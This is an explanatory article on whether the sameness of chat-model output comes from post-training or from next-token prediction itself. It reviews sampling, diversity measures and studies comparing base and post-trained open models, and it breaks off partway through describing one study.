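# Base and post-trained language models compared: is consensus-shaped output an effect of training?

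## The claim that language models can only produce consensus, and the reply from base models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This produces a base model. Most people never use a base model, only chat models such as ChatGPT, which companies make by training a base model further to follow instructions and satisfy users. Researchers call this stage post-training.

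Some critics hold that language models can only produce consensus-shaped text, meaning text close to what most source texts say, or to what most of the people who rated answers during training would accept. A common reply is that base models give more varied answers than chat models, so the sameness comes from post-training rather than from language modelling itself. The two sides disagree about whether sameness is a limit of the technology or a side effect of how companies turn it into a product.

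### Published versions of the claim

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a version of this claim in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024). He argues that art results from a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story requires about ten thousand, while a user who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. It can take "an average of the choices that other writers have made", which Chiang equates with the least interesting choices possible. But he also allows that a program can imitate one particular writer, and there he objects that the story would be derivative, rather than average. The essay therefore supports a weaker claim than that language models can only produce consensus.

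When the University of South Australia (2025) announced his study, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, said of the language model, "It will always produce something average." He calculated that language models can score at most 0.25 on a creativity scale from 0 to 1, which he equates with the level of an average human. *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, the preprint of the study, derives this limit from the mechanism that produces the output, and Cropley thinks only a new architecture would lift it. If he is right, the same limit should apply to base models and chat models.

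The most careful version of this claim comes from the management scholar Russ McBride, whose *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) traces the sameness of model output to two steps. During training, frequent patterns affect the model's parameters much more than rare ones do. During generation, the software that picks each word seldom reaches the unlikely options, so rare ideas become "practically inaccessible". McBride grants that the trained model "contains the full distribution of the training data", and that "mean" is a loose metaphor, since no model outputs an arithmetical average. He still claims that output is pulled so strongly towards what people have written most often that unusual text almost never appears. Whether that is true depends on how the software picks words.

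### Next-token prediction, sampling and temperature

During pretraining, the model predicts real text one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

Suppose 5% of the passages that begin "Time is a" continue with "sculptor". The average penalty is lowest when the model assigns "sculptor" a probability of 5%. A model that put all its probability on the most common word would receive an infinite penalty whenever another word came next. The objective therefore pushes a base model to match the full distribution of continuations in its source text, including uncommon ones.

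The software writes by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before each draw, it replaces every probability p with p^(1/T), where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table shows how temperature changes four invented probabilities.

| Word after "Time is a" | T near 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
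|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 100% | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| thief | 0% | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| weaver | 0% | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| sculptor | 0% | 1% | 5% | 12% |

At T = 1 the sampler follows the model's own probabilities, and "sculptor" comes up about once in twenty draws, but with T near zero it never does. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p. At p = 0.9, it would keep "river", "thief" and "weaver" and drop "sculptor".

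McBride's argument is weak where it depends on these cut-offs, because anyone running an open model can change its temperature and top-p. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, sampled at T = 1 with no cut-off when they had models play rock-paper-scissors. The half of the argument about training still holds, since an idea that is rare in the source text will also be rare in the output. But a user who samples often enough will see it.

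A long passage can be unlikely to recur even when each of its tokens is probable. If every token in a hundred-token passage had a probability of 0.9, the chance of drawing that passage again would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Exact repetition is therefore a poor test of sameness, because two passages can differ in wording and still agree in everything that matters.

### How a base model becomes a chat model

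A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as a web page might. Post-training makes the model useful. Nathan Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as post-training methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model to predict the next token, but on example instructions paired with good answers. These examples show how an assistant would respond to a question, whereas on the web many different kinds of text can follow one.

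Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts those judgements, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, the model it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Unlike next-token training, which rewards a model for matching a spread of continuations, preference training rewards high scores. If one joke about coffee scores slightly higher than all the others, only the penalty keeps the model producing the others.

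Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. The model attempts a problem many times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass.

Developers combine these methods in different ways. Lambert describes repeated rounds in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and developers train on the result. West and Potts compared several recipes that start from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta's own recipe combines SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several attempts. The Tulu 3 recipe combines SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. "Post-training" therefore covers several procedures, which may not all affect variety in the same way.

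### The reply as an argument

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied directly to Chiang in a comment that a reader copied into the Tildes thread *why ai isnt going to make art*. "Base model output is not bland!" Gwern wrote, adding that it is often bizarre or hilarious. Gwern also argued that a sampler doesn't average its options. There is no letter halfway between "a" and "b", so it has to pick one and continue from there. Gwern blames the blandness on tuning, which takes a model that can imitate every style and restricts it to a narrow range. Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* describes this loss of variety as a side effect of preference training. The mode is the most probable answer, and mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few modes even though many answers would be acceptable.

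Liwei Jiang, lead author of a study of sameness across chat models, takes a similar view. KQED reported that when asked for a metaphor for time, the models overwhelmingly gave a river, while a few gave a weaver and one gave a sculptor. Chinese and American models gave similar answers. Jiang attributes this to the alignment step, in which training favours safe answers over unconventional ones. The river result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because models trained on much the same web pages might agree anyway.

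McBride gives preference training nearly the opposite role. Many people have written that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand, and a model that follows frequency will repeat the claim. Human feedback helps to correct such errors. Both accounts could be true, since the same training might remove popular falsehoods and also narrow the range of jokes.

Spelled out, the reply has five premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

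1. **Base models give more varied answers than post-trained models.** To show this, researchers must compare a base model with its own descendants, using the same questions, sampling settings and measure of variety. The prompts cannot match exactly, because a base model has not learned to obey instructions. West and Potts kept the basic wording constant, fitted the format to each model and discarded answers that did not follow the task.

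2. **The difference is not just error.** A program that printed random letters would score as highly varied. Researchers can filter out the bad answers and measure the variety of what is left, or they can choose tasks in which variety is itself correct. West and Potts did the latter when they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, where no valid answer is better than another.

3. **Post-training causes the difference.** The best evidence would come from measuring the same model before and after each stage, while separating the training method from the training data and from the format of the answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), no earlier study had isolated these. Researchers also have to check what the base model was already inclined to do. In West and Potts's test the chat models heavily favoured the number 7, but 7 was the base models'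 most frequent answer too, by a much smaller margin.

4. **The variety can be recovered.** Here a chat model, with its weights unchanged, has to produce the range that its base model had. It is not enough that a clever prompt beats a plain one; the yardstick has to be the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, supply a figure of this sort: asking for several answers with stated probabilities brought back 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing.

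5. **Varied output is not consensus-shaped.** Fifty jokes can all differ and all be conventional. This premise needs a standard from outside the comparison between models, such as the range of views or styles in the source text. Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, applied one to several open model families and found their outputs less varied than the text they had learned from. A base model could therefore be more varied than a chat model and still narrower than human writing.

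From these the reply concludes that "can only" is false.

If base models give varied and sensible answers that depart from the consensus, then the claim that language models can only produce consensus is false, whatever narrowed the chat models. The premise about cause is a reply to Cropley, who blames the architecture. The premise about recovery extends the conclusion to the models that people actually use. Without it, a critic could give up the general claim and still say that every product on the market returns the consensus, because evidence about base models alone would not refute that.

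### Where outsiders can make the comparison

Testing all of this requires a base model, and outsiders have one only where a developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Meta did so for Llama 3.1, the Allen Institute for AI for Olmo 3, and Alibaba for Qwen3. Olmo 3 is the most useful for studying cause because the institute released saved copies from every post-training stage along three parallel lines of development. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses these copies to compare 13 models across 15 tasks.

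Researchers studying closed models can vary little besides the prompt. Zhang and colleagues could try their method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but without its base model, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the original variety the method restored. The laboratories could make this comparison themselves. No such comparison is known for a 2026 flagship model, though one may exist in the system cards, the technical and safety reports that accompany major releases.

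The public evidence therefore concerns open models, most of them smaller than the leading commercial ones. West and Potts used versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The gap between base and post-trained models may be wider at larger sizes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger Qwen and Llama base models gave more varied answers than smaller ones, but that larger post-trained versions gave less varied answers than smaller ones. This trend may not hold for the leading commercial models, since their makers may have post-trained them quite differently.

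## What "varied", "consensus-shaped" and "can only" mean

To measure output diversity, researchers give a model the same prompt several times and score how much the answers differ. The scores are based on different definitions of what makes two answers different, so one model can look more varied than another on one score and less varied on a second.

### Five measures on one set of answers

Suppose someone asks a model five times what colour to paint a front door and gets the answers "Paint it red", "Paint it red", "Go with red", "Paint it blue" and "Go with blue".

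Distinct n-grams is the number of different word sequences of length n, divided by the total number of such sequences. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used a version of it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to measure how repetitive chatbots were. The five replies contain 15 words, of which six are different, so the score for single words is 6/15, or 0.40. They contain ten two-word sequences, of which six are different, so the score for two-word sequences is 6/10, or 0.60.

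Mean pairwise embedding distance is meant to measure how much replies differ in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two replies is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Real distances would be small here because every reply is about paint, but this example simplifies them to 0 when two replies name the same colour and 1 when they don't. Six of the ten pairs mix red and blue, so the mean is 0.60.

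Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a habitat. Their score starts from a table of the similarities between all n answers. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λ gives

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ),

which runs from 1, when all the answers are the same, to n, when they have nothing in common. For the door replies the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the shares of the two colours, 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 1.96. The model has given slightly fewer than two different answers.

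Another approach counts contradictions. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it (an entailment) or does neither. The classifier compares every pair of replies in both directions, and the score is the number of contradictions minus the number of entailments. If the door can have only one colour, the replies yield 12 contradictions and 8 entailments, for a score of 4.

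Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers are the same. It is calculated as C(p) = Σp², where p is the probability of each possible answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses it to compare models with people. If a model's true probabilities are 60% for red and 40% for blue, C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the effective number of answers is 1/C, or 1.92. But if only identical wording counts as a collision, C falls to 0.28 and the effective number rises to 3.57.

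### When the wording varies and the meaning does not

Now suppose the model had replied "Paint it red", "Go with red", "Red looks best", "I'd pick red" and "Red, of course". The table compares the two sets. Higher numbers mean more variety for every measure except collision probability, which falls as variety rises.

| Measure | Red and blue | Red in five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct single words | 0.40 | 0.73 |
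| Distinct two-word sequences | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 1.96 | 1 |
| Contradiction score | 4 | −20 |
| Collision probability, same wording | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Collision probability, same colour | 0.52 | 1 |

By wording, the all-red set is the more varied one. By meaning, it has no variety at all.

People write sets like this too. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowd workers write several replies to the same message, always in varied words but with either similar or different content. One worker answered a question about the first 20 minutes of something with "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more replies that meant much the same. Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but the difference mostly didn't show up in counts of distinct n-grams. For replies to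 Reddit comments, Stasaski and Hearst report a correlation of 0.34 between distinct n-grams and the intended variety of content. The correlation was 0.62 for their best contradiction score and 0.63 for human raters.

When a model wrote the replies and only the temperature changed, the order reversed. Distinct n-grams then correlated with temperature at 0.89, and the same contradiction score at only 0.44. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature and similar settings mainly change form rather than content. This weakens one reply to critics, that a user who finds a model bland can turn up the temperature. A study of post-training also has to measure meaning, since in Olmo 3 the meaning narrowed while the wording stayed varied.

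Meaning-based scores also have problems. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) split diversity into variety (the number of groups), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the groups are). They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one component at a time and checked whether 21 measures ranked them correctly. No measure did this reliably for all three components. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did poorly enough that they advise against using it. They recommend graph entropy, followed by the Vendi score. Their collections were far larger than the handful of answers in a typical model comparison, so their ranking of the measures may not hold there.

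Friedman and Dieng identify a weakness of averages that matters for small sets. If a model gives two, four or eight equally common and wholly different answers, the average distance between two draws, which here is the chance that they differ, is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8. A model that went from eight answers to four would lose half its Vendi score but only a seventh of its average distance.

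None of these measures separates variety from error. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that even a random set of sentences can look diverse in form and content.

### Four senses of "consensus-shaped"

If a town is divided over whether front doors should be red or blue, "consensus-shaped" advice on which to choose could be any of four things. It could be purple, the average of the two, or whichever colour more people like. It could also be the answer that raters approved during training, or "It depends on the house", which doesn't commit to a colour. Critics often switch between these senses, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

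**The average of views.** Suppose half the source text recommends red and half blue. A model that has learned this gives each word a probability of 50%, and the sampler draws one of them, so about half the replies will say red and half blue. None will say purple, unless some of the source text did. The model predicts each later word from the ones before it, so a reply that says "red" will go on to give reasons for red. A temperature near zero removes the variety but still doesn't mix the colours.

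The word "average" is partly accurate, because training combines the probabilities from different sources. The average of "always red" and "always blue" is an even chance of each, so the model can still produce either view.

Standard models have a technical limit that can produce something closer to a blend. To predict the next word, a model computes one list of numbers, its hidden state, and scores every word in the vocabulary against it. Chang and McCallum (2022) show in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that this makes some ways of splitting probability between words impossible. In their example, a jester debates whether to bow first to the king or to the woman, and then decides on "the …". Ideally "king" and "woman" would each get 40%, but GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, puts 20% on "queen" and 10% on "man".

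The reason is that the model's vectors for these four words roughly satisfy king + woman = queen + man. The scores of "king" and "woman" add up to about the same total as those of "queen" and "man", so the model can't raise one total without raising the other. If the equation held exactly, "king" and "woman" could not both exceed 25%. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves more generally that if the hidden state has too few dimensions, there is some context in which the model cannot match the true distribution. This limits what a model can express, but it pulls probability towards related words, which need not be the popular ones.

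**The most common view.** Suppose 90% of people prefer red and 10% prefer blue. A model that repeats this split is as diverse as the population, yet about nine in ten of its answers agree with the majority. Someone who asks it five times has a 41% chance of hearing "blue" at least once. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic when it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They list as a limitation that such a model will express common opinions more often, even harmful ones.

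Skobelev and colleagues compare variety directly, using a collision ratio, R, which is the model's collision probability divided by the population's. At R = 1 the model has calibrated diversity: its answers coincide as often as people's do. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates over-dispersion, or too much variety. For a population split 90/10, which has a collision probability of 0.82, four possible models compare as follows.

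| Model's answers | Collision probability | R | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% red | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 90% red, 10% blue | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 50% red, 50% blue | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 10% red, 90% blue | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The evenly split model is the most diverse but misrepresents the town. The model that prefers blue has a perfect ratio even though it reverses the town's preference, because R compares only how concentrated the answers are. Judging whether a model follows the majority therefore requires the probability of each answer as well as the ratio. It also requires choosing a population, and Sorensen and colleagues note that it is unclear whose opinions a general chatbot should match.

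**The view raters approve** may differ from the popular answer, as in McBride's ostrich example, and raters are a much smaller group than the people who wrote the training text. Sorensen and colleagues argue that RLHF implicitly fits models to the "average" human preference and so treats disagreement between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) similarly warns that training on combined preferences may encode a single consensus value system. This is the only one of the four senses that requires post-training, since base models are trained without raters.

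**Prose that avoids commitment** is the oldest of the complaints. Li and colleagues opened their 2015 paper with it, years before companies used RLHF on chatbots. Their system had learned only to predict replies in film subtitles, and its top-ranked answer to "What are you doing?" was "I don't know." It gave the same answer when asked its name, and ranked replies such as "My name is Robert" lower.

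The most probable reply can be non-committal even when most people would commit. Suppose 99% of speakers give their name, spread evenly over a thousand names, and 1% say "I don't know." Each name then has a probability of about 0.1%, and "I don't know" is ten times as likely as any of them. Li and colleagues' software searched for the most probable reply, which here is "I don't know." If it had sampled from these probabilities instead, it would have given a name 99 times in 100. This kind of blandness comes from choosing the most probable reply and requires neither a consensus among speakers nor preference training.

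### Statistical spread and different viewpoints

Answers can differ a great deal and still share one viewpoint. A model might give five answers that all recommend red, each for a different reason: it is warm, it hides dirt, it suits brick, it helps to sell houses, or visitors will notice it. Those answers would score as varied on most measures of difference in meaning, but none of them would make the case for blue.

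*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* distinguishes distributional diversity, the statistical spread of outputs, from representational diversity, the presence of different perspectives. Its measures can detect that a model's answers have narrowed, but not which perspectives were lost. Contradiction scores come closest to measuring viewpoints, though two answers may contradict each other because one is wrong. One line of Olmo 3 models still gave contradictory answers on contested topics after post-training, and the study could not determine whether this reflected several stances or incoherence.

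Conversely, answers can differ little from one another while each includes several viewpoints. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, 434 disputed questions and collected five answers to each. They had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently, so its five answers to a question were more alike than the base model's.

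Sorensen and colleagues call the chat model's behaviour Overton pluralism, meaning that it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A score computed across samples would show only a loss of variety. One such answer may be more useful than one sample from the base model to someone who wants to know what people disagree about, though anyone who wants the model to take a position will find it evasive. Lake and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the claim that chat models repeat the majority view, and partly supports the claim that they avoid taking positions.

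### Four readings of "can only"

Taken literally, "can only" is false of almost any language model. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero, so with no sampling cut-off every possible text has some chance of appearing. But that chance can be too small to matter in practice. An answer with a probability of one in a million would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of appearing at least once, and McBride's phrase "practically inaccessible" would describe it fairly.

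A useful version of the claim needs a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which concerns reasoning tasks, sets two. Below the lower one, success is so improbable that it counts as impossible. Above the higher one, the model succeeds reliably, and lucky guesses fall between the two. By that standard, one striking sentence picked from thousands of samples is weak evidence that a model can depart from the consensus, and a stated success rate over many prompts is much better evidence.

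The claim also has to specify what one may change about the model before giving up. There are four plausible readings.

On the **as-deployed reading**, people who use commercial products with ordinary prompts get consensus-shaped answers. To refute this claim, researchers would have to send plain requests to those products at their default settings and find sensible departures from the consensus at a reasonable rate. Results from base models are irrelevant to this claim.

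**Under any prompt.** One prompt that reliably produces unusual answers would refute the claim that a model can't give them under any prompt. Lake and colleagues argue that if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, the model has it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls such capabilities latent and distinguishes them from absent ones, which only training can supply. The prompt must not contain the unusual answer, because any chat model will write "Paint it turquoise" on request. The claim is much harder to support than to refute, since nobody can try every prompt. A plain request that fails is weak evidence for it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and a chat model that offers a safe colour may not have been "trying" to be original.

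A single retrained model could refute the claim that models can only produce consensus-shaped output **even after further training**. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers coincided more often than people's did. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1, the human level. On programming problems, some models started out too varied and others not varied enough, and fine-tuning corrected both.

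This is good evidence that low variety is not permanent. But the models learned to match a population, and a model that does so still mostly gives the population's majority view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses rewards to train models to state several defensible views in one answer. A critic of next-token prediction could reply that the rewards produced this variety.

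The broadest reading, and the one closest to Cropley's, is that language models can only produce consensus-shaped output **by the nature of next-token prediction**. Base models are the natural test of this reading. A single base model would refute it by reliably giving sensible answers that most people would not give.

The theory gives this reading little support. Next-token training rewards a model for matching its source text, and Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's collision probability approaches the source's as the match nears perfection. Real models don't match their source perfectly, so how much variety they retain has to be measured.

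## How much more varied base models are than their post-trained versions

Variety is easiest to compare on tasks that require it, such as generating random numbers. West and Potts gave this task to Llama 3.1 base and four post-trained versions, each at 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Llama-Instruct is Meta's chat model. The other three are stages of the Tulu 3 recipe. Tulu-SFT has only SFT, Tulu-DPO adds DPO, and Tulu-Full adds reinforcement learning.

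### Random numbers

For the task of giving a random whole number from 0 to 10, West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. They measured the distance from an even spread with Pearson's χ² statistic. Among N answers, each of the eleven numbers should appear about N/11 times, and

χ² = Σ (count − N/11)² / (N/11).

Fair draws average about 10, and higher values mean a less even spread. The base models' values were clearly higher than a true random source's, and the post-trained models' values were roughly ten or more times higher than the base models'. Of the four post-trained versions, Llama-Instruct was the least even and Tulu-SFT the most even. The 70B models, including the base models, were less even than the 8B models.

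Raising the temperature did not make the 8B post-trained models choose numbers as evenly as the base model. West and Potts raised each model's temperature in steps, up to 3, until its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but much of the extra probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

They also asked for ten random numbers in a single reply. The table gives χ² for these sequences.

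| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

At 70B, all three Tulu models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model does. They do this by avoiding repeats, as people do when they make up random sequences. A sequence with no repeats uses ten of the eleven numbers once each, so the totals are nearly equal. But ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, and most often contain three. The base models also most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained model most often produced none. In all the post-trained models except Tulu-SFT, the number also depended strongly on its position in the sequence, so a reply can contain varied numbers and still closely resemble another reply to the same prompt.

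### Games against an opponent who can predict the next move

West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. A model that gave each move a probability of one third would break even on average, while one that put all its probability on a single move would lose every round.

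In this version of hide-and-seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places and the program searches the place the model is most likely to have picked. A model that picked perfectly at random would escape six times in seven. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
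|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column. Its lead was widest in hide-and-seek, where the 8B base model escaped in 66.9% of rounds and Tulu-Full in 22.4%. In rock-paper-scissors, Tulu-SFT came within seven points of the base model at both sizes.

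The base models were still far from random. They lost almost half their rounds of rock-paper-scissors, whereas a random player would lose a third, and their most likely move typically had a probability of about 0.5. The post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and in some rounds the 70B Llama-Instruct gave one move a probability close to 1.

West and Potts held the base model constant, so these large differences can't come from pretraining. But a player that moved at random would have beaten every model in the table. The games therefore show that base models are less predictable, not that they have more ideas.

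### Poems judged by people

The poetry test comes closer to measuring ideas. West and Potts asked the 70B versions of the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full for four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they took five poems from each model and had online workers compare random pairs. Workers picked the more original poem in some comparisons, the more pleasant one in others, and the one they preferred in the rest. The four topics and three criteria made 12 contests of 15 poems each. The table counts how often each model wrote the winning poem.

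| Contest | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and goes on to neurotransmitters and synapses. Three of one post-trained model's five coffee poems begin "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two begin "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly".

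The study is small, and its rankings are rough because each contest had only 60 comparisons, or about eight per poem. If the three models had been equally likely to win, the base model would have had a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests, so its sweep is fairly good evidence that its lead is real. It would have had about a 1 in 5 chance of winning none of the pleasantness contests, so that result could easily be chance.

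Winning a contest also depends on the best of five poems rather than the typical one. By workers' preference, the median base-model poem ranked between tenth and eleventh out of 15. Preference was almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08) and modestly correlated with pleasantness (0.34). Although the most original poem on each topic was one of the base model's five, a reader who asked it for a single poem would probably have been disappointed.

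### Chat requests and factual questions

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama-3-8B with its post-trained version on open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They took ten answers per prompt from each model and sorted the answers into groups with equivalent meanings, using a method from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for output diversity. A reward model then scored each answer's quality.

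| Model | Groups of equivalent answers, out of ten | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.58 | 7.62 |

By these figures, the base model is 3.15 times as diverse and the post-trained model earns 5.95 times the reward. The first ratio may be too low, because ten answers can't form more than ten groups and the base model was near that limit. The second ratio means little because a reward scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the ratio to 1.56 without changing the rankings. A reward model may also score unusual answers too low. Even so, the gap in reward suggests that some of the base model's eight groups may be failed answers. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison to motivate a system that combines the two models.

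*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) made a similar comparison on factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qwen3-14B and its base model each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 1. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 57 questions for the post-trained model and on two for the base model.

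Users often want the same answer every time to such questions. When Liu asked one post-trained model what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten answers said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. If a base model gives nine different answers to a question like that, the differences are probably mostly in wording or due to mistakes. Liu inspected the base model's answers and describes them as meaningful rather than random text, but they could still be wrong.

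### Rewording counted as variety

The size of this gap is doubtful because of how Liu grouped the answers. For each two answers, Liu counted the distinct pairs of adjacent characters that appear in both, divided that by the number that appear in either, and put the answers in the same group if the result was at least 0.4.

The method can wrongly group replies by verb instead of colour, as it does with the door replies from the previous section. "Paint it red" and "Paint it blue" share 7 of 14 pairs, for a score of 0.5, so they go into the same group. "Paint it red" and "Go with red" share only 4 of 16, for a score of 0.25, so they go into different groups.

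Longer answers have more room for rewording, so the number of groups rises with length. Liu first limited answers to 40 tokens. In a separate test on 50 questions, the post-trained Qwen3-14B averaged 3.02 groups at that limit and 8.30 at 200 tokens, so most of the apparent narrowness came from the 40-token limit. Some sameness remained at 200 tokens, where all ten answers fell into one group for 8% of questions, compared with about 0% for the base model.

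When Liu grouped post-trained answers by their embeddings instead, the share of the 790 TruthfulQA questions whose answers formed a single group rose from 40% to 79%. For 322 questions, the model had varied its wording but not its meaning. Liu did not apply this method to the Qwen base model, so these results don't show how many of its 9.26 groups differed in meaning.

The same problem can also hide real losses of variety. Liu compared Llama 3.1 8B with the final Tulu 3 model and found 9.46 groups for the base model and 9.31 for the post-trained one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the Tulu 3 recipe did worst of all in the 8B hide-and-seek test. A model can evidently keep its variety of wording on factual questions and still become very predictable when it has to choose.

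### The same prompt for both models

Base models usually get plain text prompts, while post-trained chat models get prompts in a chat template. This is the fixed layout of the conversations they were trained on, with special markers to show who is speaking. Some of the difference in variety could therefore come from the template rather than from what post-training did to the model as a whole.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five post-trained models on nine tasks, once with the full chat template and once with only the instruction. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing it doubled the average distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The items were overwhelmingly about science with the template,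 but also covered sport, health and politics without it. Even adding just the plain words "user" and "assistant" to the prompt reduced variety.

The template may also explain part of the sameness that Liwei Jiang's team found in models' metaphors for time. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) repeated that experiment with fourteen models. With templates, the models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, they also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

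Neither experiment compares post-trained models with their base models. A chat model without its template may also do something other than answer the question, which would increase the distance between its outputs and so be counted as variety. Still, Yun and colleagues show that the measured gap between base and post-trained models is probably too large when only the post-trained models are given a template.

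*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference. The study used 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, each with 50 stories that people had written before language models were widely used. Base and post-trained models received the same plain text: the idea, a short phrase introducing the story, and the first 20 tokens of one of the human stories. Each model wrote one continuation per opening. Without these openings, the base models often produced text that was repetitive or not a story.

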